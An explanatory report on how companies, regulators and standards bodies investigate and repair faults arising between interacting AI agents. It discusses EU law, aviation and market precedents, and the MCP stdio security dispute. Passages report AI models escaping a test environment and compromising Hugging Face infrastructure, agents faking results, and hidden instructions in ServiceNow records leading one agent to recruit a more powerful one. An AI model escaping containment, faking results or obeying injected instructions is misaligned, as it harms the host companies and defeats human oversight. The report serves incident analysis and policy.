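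6. *Agree a repair request.* Settle which company will make which change.
7. *Make the change.*
8. *Run the closure test.*
9. *Tell others who use the same interface.*

The investigation should have a single lead, because two separate investigations would probably produce the same two accurate but useless logs as before. For a routine fault, the interface owner's engineer, in this case B's, can lead. That engineer has an interest in finding that A should change its timer, so A's engineer should see the same joined record and be able to attach a dissent. If somebody has been hurt, or the companies already disagree about the facts, an outsider should lead.

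The last step should happen twice. B's other buyers may already be receiving duplicates, so they need a warning as soon as the lead understands the fault and a second message once the repair has passed its test. The exception is a fault that an attacker could exploit, because a public warning before the repair could do more harm than good.

### The duplicate orders on the clock

Suppose B has an unusually busy Monday, and A's agent often receives two confirmations for the same purchase. By 11:00, A has counted 31 duplicates, one more than the agreement allows in a day.

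| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 11:00 | A stops sending new orders. B continues to fulfil the genuine orders it has confirmed. |
| Monday, 12:00 | A tells B's engineer and the carrier, which holds back parcels that look like repeats. |
| Monday, 14:00 | Both companies save their logs, settings and agent versions, and note any difference between their clocks. |
| Tuesday, 11:00 | B acknowledges the fault, and its engineer takes the lead. |
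| Wednesday, 11:00 | Each company hands over its records, and the lead matches them by message number. |
| Thursday, 11:00 | B's staff start checking matching orders by hand, and the link reopens. |
| Day 7 | The lead sends the repair request and warns B's other buyers and A's other suppliers. |
| Day 21 | A and B reply. If they disagree, the independent engineer decides by day 35. |
| Day 60 | The change is live, and test copies of both agents have passed the joint test. |
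| About day 90 | A month of live logs shows no duplicates, and the lead tells the other users that the repair worked. |

Even the slowest route leaves 25 days for the engineering work. Closing the link is only the start of containment, as the table also shows. A can't buy anything from B until Thursday, so there will be pressure to reopen the link before the manual check is ready.

### Who may close the link, and who pays for a mistake

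Either company may close the link, since waiting for both to agree would let the failure continue. But if the 31 duplicates turn out to be goods that A deliberately bought twice in a sale, the closure will have cost both companies money needlessly.

Suppose the fault produces ten duplicates an hour, which cost $400 in total, and closing the link costs A $60 an hour and B $40. If p is the probability that the fault is real, closing the link benefits everyone together when

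p × $400 > $100,

that is, when p is above 25%. A bears only $150 of the hourly loss, so A gains by closing the link only if p × $150 exceeds $60, which means p must be above 40%. B bears $100, so its threshold is also 40%. Both companies wait too long because neither counts the carrier's $150.

A contract would make this worse if it required the company that closed the link to pay for every mistake. If A had to cover B's costs as well as its own whenever it was wrong, it would gain $90 an hour by being right and lose $100 by being wrong, so it would close the link only if p was above about 53%.

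A better rule is for each company to bear its own costs when the closure met the agreed threshold, even if the alarm proves false. A company that closes the link without meeting the threshold, or keeps it closed after the joined record has cleared the other company, should pay the other's costs. If A and B also had to compensate the carrier for duplicates during an incident, split 60:40 like their repair costs, A would pay $240 an hour and B $160, and both thresholds would fall to 25%.

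These figures are invented, but the calculation can be repeated with real ones. It must also include the harm from going without the service. If the medicine dispenser from the earlier example stops ordering refills, a patient may run out. Its maker therefore needs someone who can place orders by hand before it closes anything.

A marketplace operator can do some of this automatically. Reid and colleagues suggest tiered circuit breakers, modelled on those in stock markets, that slow or pause activity when shared monitoring detects a destabilising pattern.

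### What an investigator needs to see

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that reporting systems built on public information leave out the information that explains an agent's behaviour. They divide the possible causes into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page) and cognitive factors (such as misunderstanding a request). To tell these apart, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used. They recommend that developers and deployers keep this material and provide it to investigators on request.

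The framework is an argument based on systems safety methods, and it concentrates on why an agent behaved as it did. For the duplicate orders, the investigator needs evidence of this from both owners and must also compare their assumptions. If A's timer is ordinary code, the message logs and a description of the timer are enough. If a language model decides when to resend, the investigator also needs the model's inputs and any record of its reasoning.

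A recent case shows how outsiders can get such access. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three investigators, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, then spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

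That statement lets readers tell whether secrecy affected the findings. However, the case is an unauthorised attack, not a failure in which two companies' agents both met their specifications. The investigators also depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Investigating only the worst cases in depth would also suit interface faults, because a few thousand dollars of duplicates wouldn't justify hiring a team of outside experts.

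### What the AI Act makes each provider report

European law already requires some companies to investigate and report. Article 72(2) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it in use and, where relevant, analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale.

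The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists what counts as a serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report the incident within 15 days of when it or the deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law. The provider may send an incomplete report first. After reporting, it must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

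The provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The European Commission would count configuration changes and modified log files as alterations. Closing the link between the agents is therefore a safer way to contain a fault in a high-risk system than changing a timer.

The duplicate orders fall outside these rules because buying goods isn't a high-risk use. The hiring example comes closer to falling under them. Suppose a recruitment agency owns the agent that turns CVs into data, the employer owns the agent that scores applicants, and hundreds of parents on leave lose their chance of an interview because of the misread empty field.

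Under the draft guidance, a system malfunctions if it doesn't perform as intended or falls short of its technical documentation. By that definition, neither agent malfunctioned. But the draft also lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction, and it treats an incident as the cause of harm if the harm wouldn't have occurred without it. Either provider could therefore have a duty to report. Each could also check its own logs, find that its agent worked as documented, and conclude that it has nothing to report.

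Even if both report, their reports may go to different authorities. A report goes to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. If the provider doesn't know where that was, the draft uses the deployer's business location. If the agency and the employer are in different countries, their suppliers might therefore contact different authorities. Nugteren adds that the provider of a powerful general-purpose model reports to the EU's AI Office instead, so details about the model's tendencies are reported separately from details about its deployment.

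The law reduces the problem a little. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, so it should learn of both reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the AI Omnibus extends the AI Office's exclusive powers over systems built on general-purpose models to cases where the system and the model come from the same corporate group. But Article 73 doesn't require anyone to match two reports about one interaction, and neither report would contain the other company's logs.

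### The criticism of the draft

In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue more broadly that the draft guidelines assume one system causes an incident in a single occurrence. They say the draft therefore misses harm that emerges from interactions or accumulates from many small events. They want the guidelines to recognise explicitly that unexpected behaviour can arise from a system's interaction with other AI systems. They also want confidential reporting channels for users, researchers and whistleblowers.

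The complaint about interactions is sound but somewhat overstated. The draft covers indirect causes, and testing whether the harm would have happened anyway can identify more than one cause. However, nearly all the draft's examples involve one AI system and the people who rely on it, so a provider looking for guidance on an interface fault won't find any.

Some of their examples would also remain outside Article 73 after their proposed change. Petrol stations' pricing algorithms, for instance, aren't on the list of high-risk uses, so better guidelines wouldn't make their owners report rising prices. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated traders reacting to one another briefly wiped nearly a trillion dollars off share prices. This shows that such harm can happen quickly, but financial regulators would be better placed to deal with a repeat.

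In R7, Nugteren recommends that the Commission and the AI Office issue guidance on joint investigations, covering when companies must coordinate, what they should share at a minimum, and what the AI Office does when an incident crosses borders. R7 also includes voluntary pilots to test what investigators might disclose afterwards. In R8, Nugteren recommends a way for civil society, researchers and users to submit evidence of a suspected incident between agents.

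R8 would help with the hiring fault. Neither supplier can see who is missing from the interviews, but a parents' group that hears the same story from forty applicants might notice the pattern. R7 addresses the central problem, which is that each company investigates its own half of the failure, but guidance can't force a company to share its logs. Nugteren would develop the details through pilots before making them formal standards, which is sensible given how few such incidents anyone has investigated.

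The Future of Privacy Forum reported in summer 2026 that the Commission had not yet published the final guidance, so the draft's treatment of interactions hadn't changed at that point. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which leaves time to improve the draft. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on plans for monitoring high-risk systems after release, and could use it to explain what Article 72(2) requires when a high-risk system interacts with one that belongs to somebody else.

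The European Commission has begun questioning developers directly. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Their answers should reveal more than a voluntary statement would, but the Commission is questioning one developer at a time.

### Security flaws and financial firms

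Two other European laws have shorter deadlines. One is the Cyber Resilience Act, whose Article 14 has applied since 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers of products with digital elements must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, through a single platform that serves the national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must also inform affected users.

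Each manufacturer reports on its own product, even when the flaw is in a component from another supplier. Article 13 requires the manufacturer to tell the component's maker, but that article doesn't apply until December 2027. Until then, a manufacturer could meet its reporting duty under the Act without contacting the company best able to repair the flaw.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, comes closer to requiring a shared investigation. A firm must identify, document and address the root causes of its technology incidents. Its contracts with technology suppliers must require the suppliers to help during an incident, either free or at a price agreed in advance. The firm remains fully responsible to its regulator even if a supplier caused the problem.

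Suppose a bank uses one supplier's agent to read payment instructions and another's to send the money, and a slow reply between the agents causes double payments. The bank can require both suppliers to help and can combine their records, as the hospital can on a medical network. This works less well between two banks whose agents deal with each other, because each bank has rights against its own suppliers but not against the other bank.

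| Rule | First report | Must someone find the cause? | Can the investigator involve another company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days at most, less for the gravest incidents | Yes, the provider | Not under this article |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | 24 hours | The final report on a severe incident gives the likely cause | Not under this article |
| DORA | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it | Yes, the financial firm | Yes, its technology suppliers, through their contracts |

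DORA's method doesn't depend on anything specific to banking, so A could put the same promise of help into its contract with its agent's supplier.

### How aviation investigates with the companies in the room

Aviation has long dealt with accidents that involve an airline, an aircraft manufacturer, an engine maker and air traffic control. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international aviation rules, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and manufactured may each send a representative, who can bring technical advisers from the companies.

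In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board appoints an investigator-in-charge and invites companies to join the investigation as parties if their employees or products were involved and they can supply useful technical staff. Lawyers, insurers and people claiming compensation can't take part. The companies' engineers help collect facts under the board's direction and may propose findings, but the board does its own analysis and decides the probable cause.

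Federal law also prevents anyone from using the board's report as evidence in a claim for damages. This separates the board's opinion about the cause from the court's decision about who pays. The protection doesn't extend to the underlying facts, so an injured passenger can still learn what happened and sue.

An investigation doesn't guarantee a repair. The NTSB, for example, can recommend changes but can't order them. Under the EU's Regulation 996/2010, whoever receives a safety recommendation must reply within 90 days with the action taken or planned, or the reasons for taking none. The repair request for the duplicate orders applies the same rule, but with a deadline of ten working days.

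The system has a conflict of interest, because the engineers who understand an aircraft best often work for a company that expects to be sued. A RAND study, *Safety in the Skies* (2000), warned about this and urged the NTSB to use independent experts more. A and B would face the same problem on a smaller scale, because B's engineer knows the selling agent best and would rather not find fault with it.

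A and B can copy the NTSB's roles fairly easily. They can let the independent engineer lead serious investigations, include technical staff from both companies and the carrier, and keep their lawyers out of the fact-finding. But they can't copy the NTSB's authority. The NTSB can demand evidence from a company that refuses to cooperate, while the engineer has only the rights granted in the contract. A contract between A and B also can't stop the carrier from using the findings in court.

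### Five reasons to keep quiet

Companies have several reasons to withhold evidence from a joint investigation, and some are easier to deal with than others.

*Legal privilege* lets a company keep certain communications with its lawyers, and certain documents prepared for a lawsuit, out of court. A company may therefore ask its lawyers to commission the investigation and then refuse to share the result, because sharing it can forfeit the protection. The protection can still fail. In 2020 a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a data breach report that its lawyers had commissioned from a consultant, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. A and B could investigate the facts jointly, expecting a court to see the findings, and take legal advice separately.

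Trade secrets are a problem if the record includes an agent's reasoning. The independent engineer can read that material at A's office and give B only the conclusions. The Hugging Face investigation used a similar arrangement, with outsiders working on the developer's premises and a published statement about redactions.

Competition law matters more in a marketplace than between a buyer and a seller. Rival sellers that pool records of prices and sales could use them to coordinate prices, which European law prohibits. But an investigator can diagnose the duplicates from message numbers, message types and times alone, so the marketplace can remove the prices before sharing the records.

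*Personal data* can often be removed from the record too. Reid and colleagues describe a technique in which an agent works with placeholders, such as a customer number, while separate software keeps the real values. If A's agent already works this way, A can share its log without the names. European data protection law also forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, so the companies should save only the affected messages.

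The *fear of admitting fault* is the hardest obstacle to remove. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission made clear when it published its reporting template for powerful general-purpose models that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That reassures a company about its regulator, but a victim can still use the reported facts to support a claim. Keeping quiet is also risky, because under the EU's product liability directive a court presumes a product was defective if the company fails to disclose required evidence.

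A and B will have less to fear from each other if they agree that neither a notice of a fault nor a repair counts as an admission, and that they won't use the lead investigator's conclusions against each other. The agreement should not restrict the use of the logs, because both companies will need them if they later argue about money, as will anyone else who has lost money.

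## When the fault lies in a shared protocol or there is no contract

A and B can repair their own link, but not a message standard that many other companies' agents also use. If the standard doesn't require an order number, every pair of companies that follows it can produce duplicates. As the example of twenty pairs showed, the protocol steward can make the cheapest repair but loses nothing from the duplicates. It also has no contract with A or B, and usually no legal duty to improve a document that anyone may use for free.

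A new version can also break working links. Suppose the steward makes the order number compulsory, and B installs the new version on Monday while A waits until Friday. If B's agent rejects orders without a number, A can't buy anything for four days. If B's agent accepts both kinds of order, A can keep buying, but the duplicates continue. Stewards often keep both versions running for a while to avoid cutting anyone off. If the twenty pairs switched at an even pace over a year, they would still lose about $960,000 to duplicates, more than ten times the cost of the protocol change.

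In July 2026, developers had to make this kind of switch when the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed sessions so that operators could spread requests over many machines. MCP is a widely used open standard that connects AI applications to outside tools and data. Sessions had let a server remember a client from one request to the next. The announcement warned of "some migration cost" for developers whose products relied on them (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

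Another change listed in the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) could lead to duplicate orders. Under the old version, a client whose connection broke could reconnect and collect the answer it had missed. Now it must resend the request as a new request with a new number. If A's agent placed orders through MCP and lost the connection just after B's system had accepted one, the resent request would look like another purchase unless the order carried its own number. This is an inference from the changelog, not a reported failure. The maintainers had a good reason for the change, but it leaves whoever builds each tool to recognise repeats.

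### The dispute over MCP's local connections

MCP includes a local connection method called stdio, in which an AI application starts a tool's program, known as a server, on the same computer and exchanges messages with it directly. A setting in the application contains the command that starts the server.

In April 2026 the security company OX Security argued that this design was unsafe because MCP's official software development kits (SDKs) run whatever command the setting contains. If a product lets strangers influence the setting, they can run programs on its machines. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports more than 30 disclosures to the makers of affected products and at least ten vulnerabilities rated high or critical.

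OX's table lists ten products but gives two of them the same vulnerability number. It marks three as patched, six as reported and one with a warning. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* says more than ten vulnerabilities had been patched, which doesn't match the table. The figure of 200,000 servers is OX's upper estimate; OX counted about 7,000 publicly accessible ones.

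OX wanted the problem fixed at the source and suggested that the SDKs run only servers declared in advance in a manifest, or only commands on an approved list. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post whose author promotes a competing tool, lists two more requests, that developers be required to switch on a "dangerous mode" before using changeable commands and that marketplaces be required to verify the servers they offer. According to the post, OX contacted Anthropic, which created MCP, on 7 January 2026. Anthropic declined to change the design.

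### What Anthropic said

Most of what is known about Anthropic's position comes from OX. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reported that "expected" was the only word Anthropic had put on the record, and that Anthropic hadn't answered VentureBeat's request for comment. flyingpenguin quotes a full sentence that Anthropic reportedly sent to OX. The table separates these statements from others attributed to Anthropic.

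| Statement | Who made it | How directly it is known |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is "expected" | Anthropic | VentureBeat treats it as on the record |
| The design is "a secure default" | Anthropic, in a reply to OX | Second-hand, through flyingpenguin and OX Security |
| Developers are responsible for checking inputs | OX, describing Anthropic's view | OX's paraphrase |
| Application authors are responsible for checking inputs | LangChain, which makes an agent framework | Quoted by flyingpenguin |
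| Developers should use stdio adapters "with caution" | Security guidance that Anthropic reportedly updated after OX's first report | Reported by SecurityWeek and flyingpenguin |
| Stdio "itself is not inherently vulnerable" | The MCP project | The project's own documentation |

The last statement comes from the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*. It is the clearest public defence of the design, but it represents the project's position, not Anthropic's.

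### Whether the SDKs should change

OX argues that because the same mistake turned up in product after product, leaving each developer to avoid it hasn't worked. According to flyingpenguin, the makers of one product, Flowise, had restricted which commands it would accept, but OX got past the restriction. A safer SDK would also protect the customers of developers who had never heard of the problem. In Calabresi's terms, the people who maintain the SDKs may be the cheapest cost avoider, since they would make one repair in place of dozens.

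On the other side, starting a program is the whole purpose of stdio. The SDK can't check whether a command came from the computer's owner or from a stranger, but the product that collected the command often can. A software developer commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* argued that restricting the command would achieve little, because someone who controls both the command and the server can put the harmful code in the server. A list of approved commands would also block any legitimate server whose command wasn't on it. SecurityWeek notes that GitHub's own installation withstood OX's tests, so it is possible to use the protocol safely.

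These are good reasons to doubt that an approved list would solve the problem. They are weaker against the "dangerous mode", which only makes a developer decide whether strangers could reach the setting and doesn't require the SDK to judge any command. Still, some developers would switch it on without thinking, and existing products would stop working until somebody updated them. OX's claim that a change in the SDKs would protect everyone instantly is too strong, because developers would first have to install the new SDK in each product.

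The MCP project had already given product makers part of the responsibility. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) requires applications that install local servers with one click to show the user the exact command and get consent before running it. The proposal is now final and did not break existing servers. But a consent box is little use in a product that starts servers on a remote machine with nobody watching.

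### Who governed the protocol

Anthropic had donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation a month before OX contacted the company. Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) announced the transfer on 9 December. Anthropic set up the foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block, as a fund under the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, but the existing maintainers kept control of MCP's technical direction.

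Under the Model Context Protocol's governance rules, those maintainers hold their positions as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. Core maintainers steer the specification, and lead maintainers appoint and remove them and can veto any decision. Model Context Protocol's *Maintainer update* (2026) announced on 8 April that Den Delimarsky, who wrote the proposal on consent, had become the second lead maintainer, alongside David Soria Parra. Both work at Anthropic. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) shows that the core maintainers include employees of Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI.

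So Anthropic as a company could not formally order the change, but its employees could block it. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic still maintains the SDKs, while the governance rules assign that work to individual maintainers. OX's request probably reached people who could act on it. But a reply from Anthropic wasn't a decision by the project, and the project had published no post about the OX report on its blog by late August.

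The July revision lists no change to how stdio starts local servers. It does introduce a policy that gives developers at least twelve months' notice before the maintainers remove a feature. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that there was previously no formal policy, so breaking changes could arrive without warning. In this revision, the maintainers were willing to break existing products to make MCP easier to run at scale, so the fact that a safer default would break some products isn't by itself a decisive argument against OX's request.

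Anyone can join the Security Interest Group of the Model Context Protocol and raise the matter again there. The group's remit includes the isolation of programs that stdio starts. It assesses a problem and passes it to whoever owns that part of the protocol, but it can't make the change itself.

### What a steward could owe its users

From December 2027, Article 24 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will impose a few duties on some stewards, namely organisations that provide sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use. They must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they are involved in development. The Act exempts them from fines. The duties apply to software such as an SDK, but probably not to a written specification alone. The article doesn't oblige a steward to redesign a feature that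 works as intended.

It would be more useful for a steward to agree voluntarily to answer each repair request by a fixed date, with reasons, even if the answer is no. MCP's governance rules already expect lead maintainers to explain their reasoning in public, so this duty would mainly add a deadline. If the steward refused a request, it would also say which companies must handle the problem and publish a test they could run on their products. Nobody has tried this on a protocol for AI agents, so the case for it rests on argument and on the similar rule for aviation safety recommendations.

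If a refusal came with reasons, product makers would at least know that the job was theirs. In the stdio dispute, they had to work this out from a single word and other people's summaries of private messages.

### ServiceNow changed the instructions

A company that controls the whole system may also decide that a risky behaviour is correct. ServiceNow sells software for running help desks and other office work, and its Now Assist agents can find each other and share tasks. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni reported that instructions hidden in a record could lead a harmless agent to recruit a more powerful one, even when ServiceNow's protection against such instructions was on. The agents normally act with the permissions of the employee who started the task, so they could reach data that the author of the hidden instructions couldn't.

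Three defaults made this possible. The standard language models supported discovery, agents published to the same channel joined the same team, and each new agent was visible to its teammates. AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello told The Hacker News that this is expected behaviour under those settings and "isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow confirmed that the system worked as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk.

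Customers can protect themselves by requiring a person to approve powerful actions and by putting agents with different jobs in separate teams. ServiceNow could therefore argue that it sells a flexible product, that each customer knows best which agents should cooperate, and that a stricter default would break workflows that depend on discovery. But every customer then has to find and change the same settings, and AppOmni says that many administrators don't know the grouping happens. ServiceNow could have made new agents hidden by default while leaving existing ones alone. (AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, so it gains when customers worry about them.)

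ServiceNow's reply left its customers to make the repair. Clearer documentation may lead some of them to change their settings, but it wouldn't pass a closure test, because a new system with the default settings would behave as before.

Both disputes concern attacks, for which it is easier to assign responsibility than for a failure caused by two mismatched timers. They are still the best available evidence of how the owners of shared agent technology respond to requests of this kind. Two cases are too few to establish how common the response is, especially since security companies chose which ones to publicise.

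### Telling every owner at once

When a fault affects dozens of companies, someone has to tell them all before any of them publishes a repair, because attackers can study the repair and use it to attack the others. Security researchers use coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately informs the affected companies and everyone agrees on a publication date.

FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, wrote *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) for faults that affect many suppliers. According to HackerOne's summary, its main principles include building relationships before an incident, responding quickly if the news leaks, and using a coordinator where appropriate. One such coordinator, CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, can bring the finder and all the suppliers into one case. By default, it publishes the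 fault 45 days after the first report, whether or not a repair exists. The deadline gives suppliers a reason to act, though CERT/CC can't order them to.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has adopted part of this method. Under its disclosure policy, maintainers who receive a report about one SDK must check whether the others have the same fault, so that all the repairs can be released together. If the cause lies in the specification, they discuss it with the specification's maintainers. But the project also keeps a list of intentional behaviours that don't count as vulnerabilities, and the policy warns that stdio "is not a sandbox", meaning it doesn't restrict what a server can do. A finder who disagrees with the list needs someone outside the project to review the case.

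The same question of ownership arises in the CVE system, which assigns identifiers to publicly known vulnerabilities. A fault linked to a shared specification gets a single identifier covering all affected products if nobody can follow the specification safely. Otherwise, each vulnerable product gets its own. A flaw in HTTP/2, which carries much of the web's traffic, received a single identifier in October 2023. The stdio problem received separate identifiers for separate products, which fits the view that developers could have avoided it.

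That system works well for products someone has tested. But a company that searches for MCP's name won't learn about an untested product with the same weakness. The numbering rules also determine only how to count a fault. Fixing the SDK may still take the least work, even if every product could have protected itself.

Coordinated disclosure wouldn't normally cover the duplicate orders, because no attacker is involved. A trade association could still copy the method by keeping a list of companies that use the ordering standard, sending all of them the same repair request, and setting a deadline for replies.

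### Standards bodies

A standards body can fix a flaw in a shared protocol by changing the specification. In August 2009 a researcher found a flaw in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and a group of suppliers began working on it privately. Someone else found it independently and posted it to a public mailing list in November. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS, published a fix in February 2010.

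The IETF could publish the repair but couldn't make anyone install it, and it worked only when both ends of a connection had it. The new standard warned that a client could protect itself fully by refusing servers that lacked the repair, but would then be unable to connect to many servers. For a time, most software therefore kept connecting to servers without it.

Anyone can also submit a draft asking the IETF to consider a problem. Mohiuddin's *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, for example, proposes protections for developers who use MCP. An individual's draft isn't binding, though, and MCP's maintainers would still decide what goes into the protocol.

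### Two instructions in the cockpit

Other industries have made repairs of this kind through an authority above the component owners. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance device called TCAS. When two aircraft come too close, their devices coordinate so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. A ground controller may be radioing orders to the same crews without knowing the devices' instructions.

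On 31 January 2001, an air traffic controller in Japan confused two Japan Airlines flights and ordered the wrong one to descend. That plane's collision-avoidance device advised a climb, but the captain followed the controller. The other crew followed their device and also descended. The planes missed each other by less than 200 metres, and a violent last-second manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

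The same conflict led to a midair collision that killed 71 people over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002. A controller ordered a Russian passenger jet to descend, and seconds later the jet's collision-avoidance device advised a climb. The passenger jet's crew kept descending, and the crew of a cargo jet followed their own device's advice to descend.

The controller was partly responsible, having noticed the danger too late. But the German investigators also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The operating manual for the Russian aircraft gave priority to the controller, while the cargo crew had learned to follow TCAS. No airline could settle this alone, because each crew's safety depended on what the other crew did.

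On 1 October 2002 the investigators asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, to require pilots to follow the device even against a controller's order. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003, almost 17 months after the collision and nearly three years after the near miss. Part of the delay was the time needed to investigate. Japan's final report on the near miss might have helped to prevent the collision, but it appeared eleven days afterwards, on 12 July 2002.

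The new rule settled which instruction takes priority and required no new equipment. A software repair took far longer. The EU gave existing aircraft until December 2015 to install an improved version of TCAS, which is better at reversing its advice when one aircraft does the opposite of what it should. A steward facing an expensive protocol change could similarly start with a rule of interpretation, such as "treat an identical order within two minutes as a repeat until the buyer confirms it".

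### One price limit for every exchange

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 was mostly over in little more than half an hour. The exchanges had different rules for disorderly trading, so the New York Stock Exchange could slow trading in a falling share, but sell orders could still go to exchanges that hadn't. Some shares in large companies briefly sold for a cent. Exchanges and regulators later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' earlier prices.

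An exchange that paused trading alone would lose business to its competitors and might not stop the fall. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, can require the exchanges to act together. On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash, it approved a temporary rule under which every exchange would pause trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10% within five minutes.

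The permanent fix took almost three years. The exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body wrote a joint plan, known as Limit Up-Limit Down, that prevents trades outside a band around a share's recent average price.

| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2010 | Flash Crash | |
| 5 April 2011 | The exchanges file the joint plan | 11 months |
| 31 May 2012 | The SEC approves a revised version as a trial | 14 months |
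| 8 April 2013 | The first shares come under the plan | 10 months |
| 11 April 2019 | The SEC makes the plan permanent | 6 years |

Drafting, consultation and changes to the exchanges' systems each took many months. The SEC had also postponed the start from February 2013. The long trial proved useful on 24 August 2015, when the plan triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them in funds that investors were struggling to price. The exchanges later revised how trading resumes after a pause.

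In both industries, an authority already existed and its members had accepted its rules. The repair still came only after a disaster, although the exchanges had a temporary measure within weeks. For MCP, the nearest equivalent so far is advice from the US National Security Agency. Its guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published in May, describes gaps that need attention before anyone uses the protocol where security is critical. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, the agency attributes much of the risk to how companies implement MCP. The agency did not order the maintainers or those companies to change anything.

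### Refusing to connect

Without a contract, a steward's help or a regulator, a company still controls its own systems. Even if A can't find out who owns B's agent, it can lengthen its timer, have a clerk approve resends or limit what its agent spends with an unknown seller. OX similarly advises companies that use MCP to keep sensitive services off the public internet, run servers in a restricted environment and install them only from verified sources.

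A can also threaten to stop buying from B. But the duplicates cost A $3,000 a month, so if A earns more than that from goods it can't get elsewhere, it will keep buying, and B may guess this. The threat is even weaker if losing one small buyer would cost B less than the repair.

Refusal works better when a few companies control one side of nearly every connection. In October 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced that their browsers would stop accepting two outdated versions of TLS in early 2020. Website owners had to upgrade or lose most of their visitors, although no browser maker had a contract with them. The makers of the most popular agents could likewise refuse sellers that ignore order numbers. Like B as interface owner, they should refuse only sellers that fail a published test.

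Mozilla turned off the old versions in Firefox in March 2020, then turned them back on within weeks because some government websites with information about Covid-19 still depended on them. It turned them off again that summer. The IETF formally retired both versions in March 2021, after the major browsers had stopped accepting them.
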